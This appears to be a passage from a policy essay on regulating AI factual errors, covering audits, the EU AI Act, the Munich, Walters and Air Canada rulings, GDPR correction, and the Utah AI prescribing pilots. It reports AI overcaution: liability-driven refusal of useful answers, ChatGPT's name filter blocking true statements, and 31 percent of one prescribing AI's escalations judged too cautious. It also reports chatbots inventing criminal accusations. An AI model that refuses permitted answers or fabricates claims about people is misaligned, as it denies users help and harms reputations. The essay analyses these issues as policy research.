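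The study shows that errors affecting millions of people can persist for decades under a law that requires reasonable procedures. It does not prove that the law failed, because nobody knows how accurate the reports would have been without it. The size of the problem became clear only when someone outside the industry measured it. A similar law for AI should require outside measurement from the start.

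The Act relies on consumers to find errors that the procedures miss. Anyone can dispute an entry, and the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete whatever is wrong or can't be verified. In the study, about four in five people who filed a dispute got a change.

However, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises the industry, estimated in 2012 that only about one in five consumers obtained a copy of their credit report in a year. Investigations of disputes were often cursory. Credit bureaus passed about 85 percent of disputed items to the lender that had supplied them, usually as a short code without the consumer's documents. The lender then checked its own records, which might contain the same mistake.

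These weaknesses have persisted. In January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax, one of the three bureaus, $15 million. Equifax had a procedure for handling disputes throughout, but the CFPB found that the company had ignored evidence consumers sent in and let deleted errors return to their reports.

Some failures would have been easy to prevent. TransUnion, another of the three, sold a service that warned businesses if a customer might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names, although it also held people's dates of birth. Over about seven months of 2011, 8,185 people had such alerts in their files. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, learned of his alert when a dealer refused to sell him a car. In 2017, a jury decided that the company had not followed reasonable procedures. Under a prescriptive rule to compare birth dates, the company would have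 known in advance that comparing names alone was not enough.

The bureaus later accepted a narrow rule of this kind. In 2017, after an agreement with state attorneys general, they stopped reporting court judgments and tax debts unless the record had been recently refreshed and included a name, an address, and a birth date or social security number. All civil judgments and about half of the tax debts disappeared from credit reports. The rule surely removed some accurate records too, much as a chatbot that declines uncertain questions will withhold some right answers.

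People would catch even fewer of an AI model's errors through disputes. The subject of a credit report can ask for a copy because the report stays on file, but a chatbot's answer about a job applicant appears once, on an employer's screen, and may differ the next time somebody asks.

### Compliance on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws left unclear what employers had to do, so employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures to show that they were complying. Some of these changed how people were treated at work, but others were what Edelman called symbolic structures, which demonstrate attention to the law whether or not they have any effect.

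The courts then began to accept the symbols as evidence. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to infer from the presence of the right structures that an employer had treated people fairly, without asking whether those structures worked. This was most common when the person suing had little power and when the judge could not easily observe what had happened inside the company.

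AI cases would often meet both conditions. A judge who can't tell whether a chatbot is reliable may rely on a certificate instead. A statute can reduce this danger by providing that a plan, policy or certificate is not in itself evidence that a company took reasonable care, and that the company must show what the plan changed.

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that making particular people responsible for diversity increased the number of women and Black people in management more than training did. Similarly, an AI rule that requires a named manager with the power to switch off a chatbot might do more than one that requires every employee to take a course.

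New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows how little a regulator may learn from paperwork. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates must have the tool independently audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants, but the tool doesn't have to pass. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

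Outsiders could not tell from the missing reports whether any employer had broken the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report might use no such tool, believe that its tool is exempt, or be ignoring the law.

The city's enforcement was also weak. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain if they don't know that an algorithm rejected them. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

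A law on factual errors could avoid the first difficulty by requiring every deployer in a defined field, such as pharmacy, to file a statement even if it thinks it is exempt. A missing statement would then be a violation that anyone could see. Avoiding the second difficulty would require inspectors who look for problems without waiting for complaints.

### What an auditor should examine

It is better for an auditor to begin with errors than with the company's documents, which mostly show how well the company writes them. The auditor could collect 30 wrong answers from complaints, logs and independent tests, and follow each through the company. For each one, the auditor would find out whether the plan included this kind of error, whether a check caught it and how long that took, what the company changed, and whether the same error has happened again since. A company with a working system will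 have missed some of the 30, but it should be able to show what it did about the ones it caught.

An auditor can test the controls directly by planting errors. The auditor could replace a current benefit rate with last year's on a copy of the city's chatbot and time how long the staff take to notice. The auditor could also slip 50 false answers into a human reviewer's queue. If the reviewer catches 45, the measured catch rate is 90 percent, and the true rate is probably between 78 and 97 percent. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who misses two-thirds of errors, as Biro's doctors did.

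Records can reveal that a required check isn't being done properly. Suppose staff grade 200 answers a week and independent tests put the error rate at 2 percent. They should find about four errors a week. A week with none would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018), and ten such weeks in a row would almost never happen. A long record with no errors therefore suggests that the graders aren't checking the answers or that someone is altering the results. Timestamps showing that one person checked 400 answers in an hour would also be evidence of a problem, since nobody can check that many properly.

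Decisions that cost money are harder to fake than meetings or policies. An auditor should ask when the company last delayed a launch, rejected a supplier's new model or switched off a feature because of errors, and who decided. If the plan has caused no inconvenience in two years, it probably isn't influencing the product.

The auditor also needs a way to learn about hazards the company has left out. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a firm gains little by listing a danger that inspectors would never find, particularly if it is expensive to fix. The firm can therefore most easily hide the dangers that only its own experts could identify. Protecting whistleblowers helps. So would promising not to fine a company for a problem it reports and fixes promptly, although the promise should not cover companies that report the same problem every year.

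Finally, the auditor should compare the error rate before and after the company adopted its plan. Even a few hundred graded answers would reveal a large change. If the error rate has not fallen, the company should have to revise the plan, even if it has followed the plan faithfully.

### The EU's duties to manage risk and quality

The EU's AI Act imposes management-based duties on providers of high-risk systems, but these do not yet apply. Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, adopt measures against them and update the analysis with data from actual use. It must also test the AI system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand, just as companies set their own limits under HACCP.

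Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, incident reports and record-keeping. It also requires the provider to set out who is accountable for each part. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, which excludes most chatbots, and they cover factual errors only where these endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

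The detail for Article 17 comes from a European standard on quality management. Standards bodies circulated a draft, prEN 18286, for comment in October 2025. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft covers a system from its first design through to monitoring in use. It includes clauses on suppliers, changes to the system, serious incidents and correcting faults.

The draft defines quality as the fulfilment of regulatory requirements, and notes that this differs from the usual standard for quality management, which includes what customers expect. A fault, or "nonconformity", is a failure to fulfil a requirement. If no law or plan limits wrong answers, a wrong answer is not necessarily a fault, and the provider may never have a duty to find and remove its cause. Regulators should ask providers to close this gap by writing their own error limits into their plans, which would make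 every breach of a limit a fault that the provider had to investigate.

The draft contains one definition that auditors can use, which describes effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out planned activities and achieves planned results. An auditor checking whether the planned results were achieved would ask for error rates as well as meeting minutes. But for most sensitive uses, such as hiring, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance before they sell a system, so there may be no outside auditor.

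### Truth as a condition of US government contracts

A government can also set conditions for the AI it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that comply with two principles, "ideological neutrality" and "truth-seeking". Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

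The second principle, read on its own, resembles an outcome standard with no number in it. The White House budget office had to turn it into contract terms, and did so mainly by asking for documents. Its December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, told agencies to include both principles in new contracts for language models and, where practicable, to add them to existing ones. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

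At a minimum, an agency must ask the seller for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system and its known limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. If the agency needs to know more, it can ask how the developer trained and evaluated the model, what standing instructions the model has, and whether another company has modified it. The memorandum discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical information such as the model's parameters.

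None of this sets an error rate or a test. A seller can provide every document for a model that is often wrong, and an official comparing two sellers would learn what each had written about its model, but not necessarily which model was more accurate. The order does make a seller pay for removing the model if an agency ends the contract because the seller broke the principles and failed to put things right. To use this sanction, the agency would have to show that the model was not truth-seeking, which is difficult without an agreed measure.

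The vagueness also allows political enforcement. The order's examples concern race, sex and diversity policies, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. An official could enforce the principle against answers the administration disliked and overlook a model that invented tax rules. Evans and colleagues feared this kind of misuse when they proposed bodies to judge AI statements.

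Agencies could make the principle much more useful without a new law by setting specific requirements in their purchase contracts. A tax agency could require a chatbot to pass a test on the agency's published rules, with a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered. It could also require the seller to maintain a hazard plan and let the agency's auditors plant errors in it. A contract binds only the company that signs it, but the largest developers sell much the same models to everyone, so other customers might also benefit.

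## Handling individual errors through correction and liability

A city whose benefits chatbot is wrong 1 percent of the time meets a 2 percent error limit, and it may also have followed its hazard plan. A tenant can still lose a month's rent because the chatbot told her the wrong deadline. Any fine goes to the government, and a better plan protects only later tenants, so she needs her own legal claim to recover the money. A person whom a model falsely calls a criminal also needs a way to stop the model from repeating the accusation.

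### Negligence and strict liability

Liability, like regulation, can depend on either a company's conduct or its AI's output. Under negligence, a company pays for the harm its AI's output causes only if it took less care than it should have, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. A court order to stop a false claim can also depend on the output alone.

Suppose a precaution would prevent ten wrong answers a year that cost tenants $5,000 each, or $50,000 in all. If the precaution costs $20,000, a company that expects every victim to sue will adopt it under either strict liability or negligence. If it costs $80,000, the company will not adopt it under either rule. Strict liability would still make the company pay the tenants their $50,000, but under negligence the tenants would bear the loss, because a court that weighs costs against harm would not call the company careless.

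The liability rules also differ in what a victim has to prove. A tenant can show that an answer was wrong by comparing it with the official rules. But to show that the company was careless, she needs evidence about its testing and design, which the company holds.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" when someone typed the name of Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop. Google's AI Overview then answered that the business was known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps, demands for money from customers who had already paid, and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills.

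The overview had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither of them. The publishers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. A search eight days later still produced much the same text.

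The publishers asked a Munich regional court for an interim injunction, an order that applies before any full trial. The court granted most of their request in its judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026). It applied a German rule that lets a court order anyone causing an unlawful interference to stop, even without fault.

Google argued that it was only showing other people's information. Germany's highest civil court had ruled in 2018 that a search engine does not have to act against a linked page until it learns of an obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole web in advance. The court had applied a similar limit to search suggestions in 2013.

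PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's three reasons for refusing to extend that protection. The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings. It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. And if Google were not responsible for those claims, the publishers might have no one to sue, since the linked websites had never made them.

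The court added that Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone, and it rejected the idea that Google need act only on obvious violations. Because the publishers had complained, the court did not decide whether Google has to check before anyone complains. A later court could still require a complaint first, so the ruling is less strict than the headlines suggested.

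Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a false statement does not become lawful because readers could disprove it with more research. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court observed that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The order forbids Google to repeat the listed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google also has to pay 80 percent of the court costs. The publishers lost on two points, including a claim that they worked with a debt collector. The court did not consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not proved it false.

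By the time of the hearing, the overviews had changed, and a newer one warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The court granted the order anyway, because Google had not made a binding promise and could not rule out that its system would produce the claims again. The publishers had not sought compensation, which normally requires proof of fault under German law.

Google told Reuters in June that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No court appears to have ruled on an appeal yet, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* (2026) lists the injunction as in force.

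Other German courts may not follow the Munich ruling. Four days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the Berlin court saw Google as providing a technical framework and thought users understood the summaries as drawn from other websites. The Berlin case did not concern reputational damage, so the two rulings can coexist for now.

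### Warnings and care in two other cases

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the claim was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

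*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the decision. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is the higher standard for public figures. He had also suffered no loss, as he admitted.

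Warnings were central to the court's first ground. A notice below the text box read that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", according to a court filing on Law360. Riehl had also seen ChatGPT respond that it could not open the link he gave it, and he knew from experience that it made things up. OpenAI would have a much harder case to defend if an employer who had never used a chatbot believed a similar answer about a job applicant.

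On negligence, the court wanted evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and Walters offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not contest this. He argued instead that releasing a model known to make errors was careless in itself. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI could not operate a language model without paying for the model's mistakes.

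Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that a large developer effectively sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it. He adds that if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim, there is little left to litigate. But he considers the case so weak that little can be learned from it, and a Georgia trial court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

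After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline did not allow this, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that explained the actual policy. A Canadian tribunal gave no weight to how easily Moffatt could have found the right answer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied the test for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that it was not responsible for its chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

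The tribunal applied a negligence test but heard no evidence about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. It still found a lack of care, noting that the airline had not explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot. In Georgia, a similar lack of evidence about procedures counted against the person suing. Who has to produce the evidence can therefore matter as much as whether the rule is called negligence or strict liability.

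| | Munich, 2026 | Georgia, 2025 | British Columbia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Did Google itself make false or unfounded claims that damaged the publishers? | Would this reader take the answer as fact, and was OpenAI at fault? | Did Air Canada take reasonable care to be accurate? |
| Warnings and links | Links to sources did not excuse Google | Warnings helped defeat the claim | A link to the correct page did not excuse the airline |
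| Result | Order to stop | Claim dismissed | C$812, including interest and fees |

McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the Canadian chatbot may not have used AI. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so its reasoning would also apply to an AI chatbot.

### The right to correction in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals another remedy. Its accuracy principle requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are not. A person can also demand that an organisation correct false data about them, and it must normally reply within a month. Only individuals have this right, so the Munich publishers could not use it.

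The Vienna privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under this law. Its April 2024 complaint to the Austrian regulator concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

The other complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The same answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT later began searching the web for such questions and stopped making the claim, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

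No final decision on either complaint appears to be public. The Austrian regulator passed its case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The Irish regulator received it in September 2024 and told TechCrunch six months later that it was still handling the complaint. A right to correction within a month protects people much less if enforcing it takes years.

Two legal questions remain. The first is whether OpenAI can satisfy the accuracy principle by warning users that answers may be wrong. A task force of EU data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that such warnings are useful but not sufficient. The second is whether a model contains personal data at all. Hamburg's regulator argued in 2024 that it does not, and that people can therefore demand corrections only to inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said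 later that year that the answer depends on the model.

### Why one fact is hard to correct

A language model has no single entry for a person's birthday that a clerk could correct, as a database does. Training spreads information across billions of numbers in the model, each of which affects many answers. Some falsehoods also have no source document to delete. No document contained the claim that Holmen had killed his sons, and the model probably produced the story as a plausible continuation about a man on whom it had little information.

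Researchers can directly change some of the facts a model recalls. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found parts of a model that were especially important for recalling a fact about a given subject. They then altered the weights there so that the model gave a different answer.

Editing a fact in a model is difficult because other facts depend on it. If an edit changes a man's birthplace from Oslo to Bergen, the model should also change its answer about which city's hospital he was born in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested 5,000 edits and found that the editing methods often failed to update related facts. Giving the model the new fact along with the question worked better. The models in both studies are old, but this last result suggests a practical remedy,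 which is to correct what the model reads rather than the model itself.

An output filter is faster still. It checks what the model writes and blocks forbidden content. The crudest filters block names. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. The filter blocked the false claim, but it also blocked every true statement that named him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

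A narrower filter could block only answers that link a person to a particular accusation. It would not affect other answers, but it would have to detect the accusation in any wording or language, and would sometimes miss it.

Retraining can change the model itself, so the correction may carry over to questions that a filter would not recognise. However, retraining a large model takes months and costs too much to repeat for each complaint. It can also fail, because a model that lacks information about a person may produce a different false claim. A sensible rule would require the company to block or correct the reported claim within days and include the case in its next round of training.

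The rule should also require a test of whether the false claim still appears. If it never appears in the answers to 300 varied questions about the person, it probably appears in fewer than 1 percent of such answers. That could still mean almost 100 false accusations a year for someone about whom people ask 10,000 questions a year, so a serious claim needs a larger test.

### False information as a product defect

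The EU's revised Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to pay compensation when a defective product causes certain kinds of harm, even without proof that they were careless. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider how the company presented the product and how people would foreseeably use it. A warning does not by itself make an unsafe product safe. The test concerns the product rather than the company's conduct, but judges must still decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a chatbot.

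The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or the Munich publishers, whose reputation suffered. It could help the parents of a child who received a wrong dose.

Even then, they would have to overcome the directive's distinction between software and information. Its preamble says that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2021 on a case against an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not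 part of the physical paper.

A company could argue that a chatbot's answer is information in the same way. The counterargument is that a newspaper only carries advice that someone else wrote, whereas the software produces the answer itself. This counterargument seems strongest for a tool that people use to calculate doses, since a wrong dose is a failure of the product's main function. It is weaker for a general chatbot that repeats bad advice about horseradish from a website. Courts will have to decide the question because the directive does not settle it.

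American courts face a similar question. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, argued that product liability does not apply to "intangible content and ideas" (quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. It is difficult to classify a factual error as either a defect in the app or an idea it expressed.

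The directive makes proof easier for victims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link to the harm once the victim shows that it is likely.

### When lawsuits are enough

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Two considerations usually favour liability. Companies tend to know more than regulators about their own risks and precautions, and lawsuits cost money only when someone is harmed, while inspectors have to visit every company. However, companies take too little care if they are likely to escape a lawsuit or could not afford to pay for the harm, and both problems favour regulation.

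Unlike most factual errors, the Munich case suits liability well. The publishers knew about the false claims, had screenshots, stood to lose a lot of business and were dealing with a company that could pay.

Small losses spread over many people rarely lead to lawsuits. Moffatt pursued a refund for 15 months and received C$650.88 in damages, which was possible only because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal that does not require a lawyer. Suppose a chatbot misstates a fee and costs 50,000 people $40 each, or $2 million in total. If one in 1,000 sues and wins, the company pays $2,000 in damages. It would not spend $100,000 on a repair to avoid that, even though the repair would save the public $2 million.

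It is also difficult to prove that a chatbot's answer caused harm, because the person harmed often can't obtain a copy of the answer, as they could with a credit report. It would help to require deployers to keep conversations for a limited period and release the relevant ones to anyone with a plausible claim, though this would create some privacy risk. Bringing a case is also often hardest for the people who are least able to check an answer.

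A company's ability to pay matters most for rare, severe errors. Suppose a small company's dosing tool has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but if the company has only $1 million in assets, its own expected loss is at most $10,000. It would therefore reject a precaution costing $50,000 a year that would remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer charged less to companies that took the precaution.

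Lawsuits are most likely to suffice when an error causes a large loss to an identifiable person who can detect the error, and the company can pay damages. False accusations of crime against named people and businesses often meet these conditions. Wrong deadlines, errors about small fees, and fatal dosage advice from small suppliers' AI systems do not, so they need rules that apply before the harm.

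Shavell also argued that a company that obeys a safety rule should not automatically escape liability. A regulator sets its rule for a typical company, and a company with unusually high risks may need to do more. A company whose chatbot meets a 2 percent error limit should therefore not be immune from a claim over one of the remaining errors.

### Whether liability makes models refuse

The main objection to strict liability is that companies would respond by withholding useful answers. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) argues that no company can make its answers completely correct. Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company might have to leave any country that followed the Munich ruling. Grünecker similarly warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement would encourage overly restrictive moderation.

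Making a company pay for all the harm its answers cause can lead it to withhold answers that do more good than harm. Suppose an answer is worth $1 to the user, earns the company 1 cent and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 of harm. The expected harm is 5 cents, far less than the answer is worth to the user. But a company that has to pay for all the harm loses an average of 4 cents per answer, so it will refuse to answer unless it can charge more. Free services are the most likely to refuse, because they have no price to raise.

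Evidence from AI is thin and mixed. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered nothing to support this. After the publishers complained, its overview about them stayed up and became more accurate. But ChatGPT's blocking of certain names shows that a company may choose the cheapest remedy even if it removes true answers.

Vaccines provide stronger evidence that liability can drive out useful products. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough led two of the three American manufacturers to stop making it. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Congress responded in 1986 with a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. An AI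 company with high revenue and mostly small claims would have much less reason to withdraw its product, but the maker of a cheap medical chatbot might also face potential liability far above its sales.

One compromise would make companies strictly liable for a false claim only if their model repeats it after someone has reported it. Companies would then have to check only disputed answers, so they would have little reason to make their models refuse other questions. This rule would suit false accusations, which can do more damage each time a model repeats them. It would not help a parent who has already given a child the wrong dose on a model's advice, so the law would still need to compensate the first victim of a dangerous answer.

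## Combining the rules for three uses

Compensation comes too late for a child who has taken a wrong dose, so dangerous uses of AI need rules that apply before harm occurs. An outcome standard or a process mandate alone rarely covers such a use well, because part of an answer is usually easy to check and the rest is not. The share that is easy to check differs between a legal research tool, a clinical assistant and a general-purpose chatbot, so each needs a different mixture of rules. The limits and sample sizes proposed here are illustrative.

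### A legal research tool

A legal research tool answers a lawyer's question and cites court decisions in support. Software with access to a database of decisions can check almost instantly whether a cited case exists, but a lawyer has to read the case to determine whether it supports the tool's claim.

A tool can do well on one of these checks and badly on the other. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two biggest legal publishers. Depending on the tool, between 17 and 33 percent of answers were false or wrongly claimed that a source supported them. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations. Every linked citation can be real even when one answer in six is wrong. In one answer, the LexisNexis tool applied a test for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had overruled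 in 2022.

The researchers tested these products in 2024, and some of their questions contained deliberate mistakes. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, tested other products for a 2025 report on legal research. Three specialist tools and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 percent on about 200 questions, compared with 69 percent for lawyers. The score also reflected the quality of the sources and how usable the answer was, so it can't be converted into an error rate. The models behind such products have improved since, so a regulator should measure current error rates before setting any limit.

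The duty should fall on the vendor, which controls the database and how the tool searches it. A lawyer who files the result in court still has a professional duty to read the cases.

| Question | Limit | Who checks | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | No more than 1 citation in 1,000 may be invented | The regulator's software checks 20,000 citations each quarter, and a lawyer looks up any it cannot find | The vendor withdraws the tool until it has fixed the fault |
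| Is the case still good law? | No more than 1 citation in 200 may rely on an overruled case without saying so | Software compares each case with a database of later rulings, and a lawyer reviews the conflicts | The vendor repairs the tool and takes the test again |
| Does the case support the claim? | No fixed limit, but an investigation if more than 8 percent of citations fail | Two lawyers read each of 400 citations, and a third settles their disagreements | The vendor traces each error to its cause and changes its plan |

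A strict limit on invented cases is workable because a vendor can prevent almost all of them. Before showing an answer, the vendor's software should check the name, court, year and reference number of every case against the database. Checking the number alone isn't enough, since a model can attach a real number to the wrong name. Once the full check is in place, an invented case usually means the check has failed.

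Checking whether sources support the claims they are cited for takes much longer. If two lawyers each spend 15 minutes on a citation, 400 citations take 200 hours. When Magesh and colleagues had someone regrade a sample of answers, the two graders agreed only about 85 percent of the time, which is enough to justify an investigation but not a fine. If 32 failures in 400 triggered an investigation, a tool with a true failure rate of 5 percent would face one less than 1 percent of the time, and a tool with a rate of 10 percent would face one about 90 percent of the time. The citations should come from 400 different answers, because one misunderstanding can make every citation in an answer fail.

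Neither the software nor the graders would detect a case that the tool left out. A lawyer may receive three genuine, relevant decisions and never learn of a fourth that goes the other way. The vendor's plan should address this risk, for example by having specialists list the essential cases for 50 questions each quarter and counting how many of them the tool finds.

When a court discovers an invented case, it could ask which tool produced it and tell the regulator. This would give the regulator free evidence of errors in practice. If a tool passes its tests but courts keep finding cases it invented, the test questions probably don't resemble the ones lawyers ask.

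### The Utah acne pilot

Clinical advice has no equivalent of the case database. Two good doctors may treat the same patient differently, so the regulator needs clinicians to judge the answers and has to decide how long they should keep doing so.

Utah is testing one approach. In autumn 2026, the company Nolla Health began letting an AI system prescribe acne creams to adults in the state without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments. It must block a request or pass it to a person if the patient has a "hard stop" condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne.

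According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes such pilots differently in several details. At first, two physicians independently approve each prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only after the physicians have agreed with the system in at least 95 percent of cases and the system has missed no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". Physicians then review decisions weekly, and later audit at least 10 percent of them each month. The safety protocol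 attached to Nolla's contract is the binding version.

One of these differences matters to anyone copying the design. According to the state, a company that misses a benchmark stays in its current stage, whereas a stage defined only by a number of patients would end even if the system had performed poorly.

The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system. Nolla may use its exemption from state rules only for services in its approved proposal, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for medical harm. The state can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

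### What agreement with doctors can show

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is easy to record, but it is a proxy for good treatment, and a regulator can misread it.

Small samples are one problem. A system that doctors would disagree with 8 percent of the time in the long run would still reach 95 percent agreement in about 18 percent of 100-patient samples. Rare dangers are even easier to miss. If 1 patient in 500 receives a harmful prescription, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the first 100 does.

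The hard stops need a different test. If 5 percent of patients have a condition that should stop the system, a sample of 400 includes only about 20 of them. A system that handles all 20 correctly could still miss as many as one in seven such patients. Because hard stops follow fixed rules, the regulator can test them by sending the system thousands of invented patients who should all be turned away, much as it tests whether a case exists. Utah says that independent firms stress-test these safeguards.

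Doctors may also agree too easily. If Nolla's reviewers missed two-thirds of the errors, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment did, the system could be wrong 12 percent of the time and still show 96 percent agreement.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how the review procedure can raise the figure. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the company's own physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

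The higher figure is hard to interpret because a second opinion on only the disputed cases can only raise it. A fairer check would also give the second physician a random share of the cases the first approved. But some disagreement does come from the doctors. If two physicians independently review every prescription, as Utah says they do in the newer pilots, the state can compare how often they agree with each other and with the AI. A 95 percent benchmark is demanding if doctors agree with each other 93 percent of the time, but weak if they agree 99 percent of the time.

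Doctronic's AI also sent 28 percent of cases to a person, and physicians considered 31 percent of those escalations too cautious. The company said it could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but it would change the system the physicians had been checking, so the affected drugs should return to an earlier stage. The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

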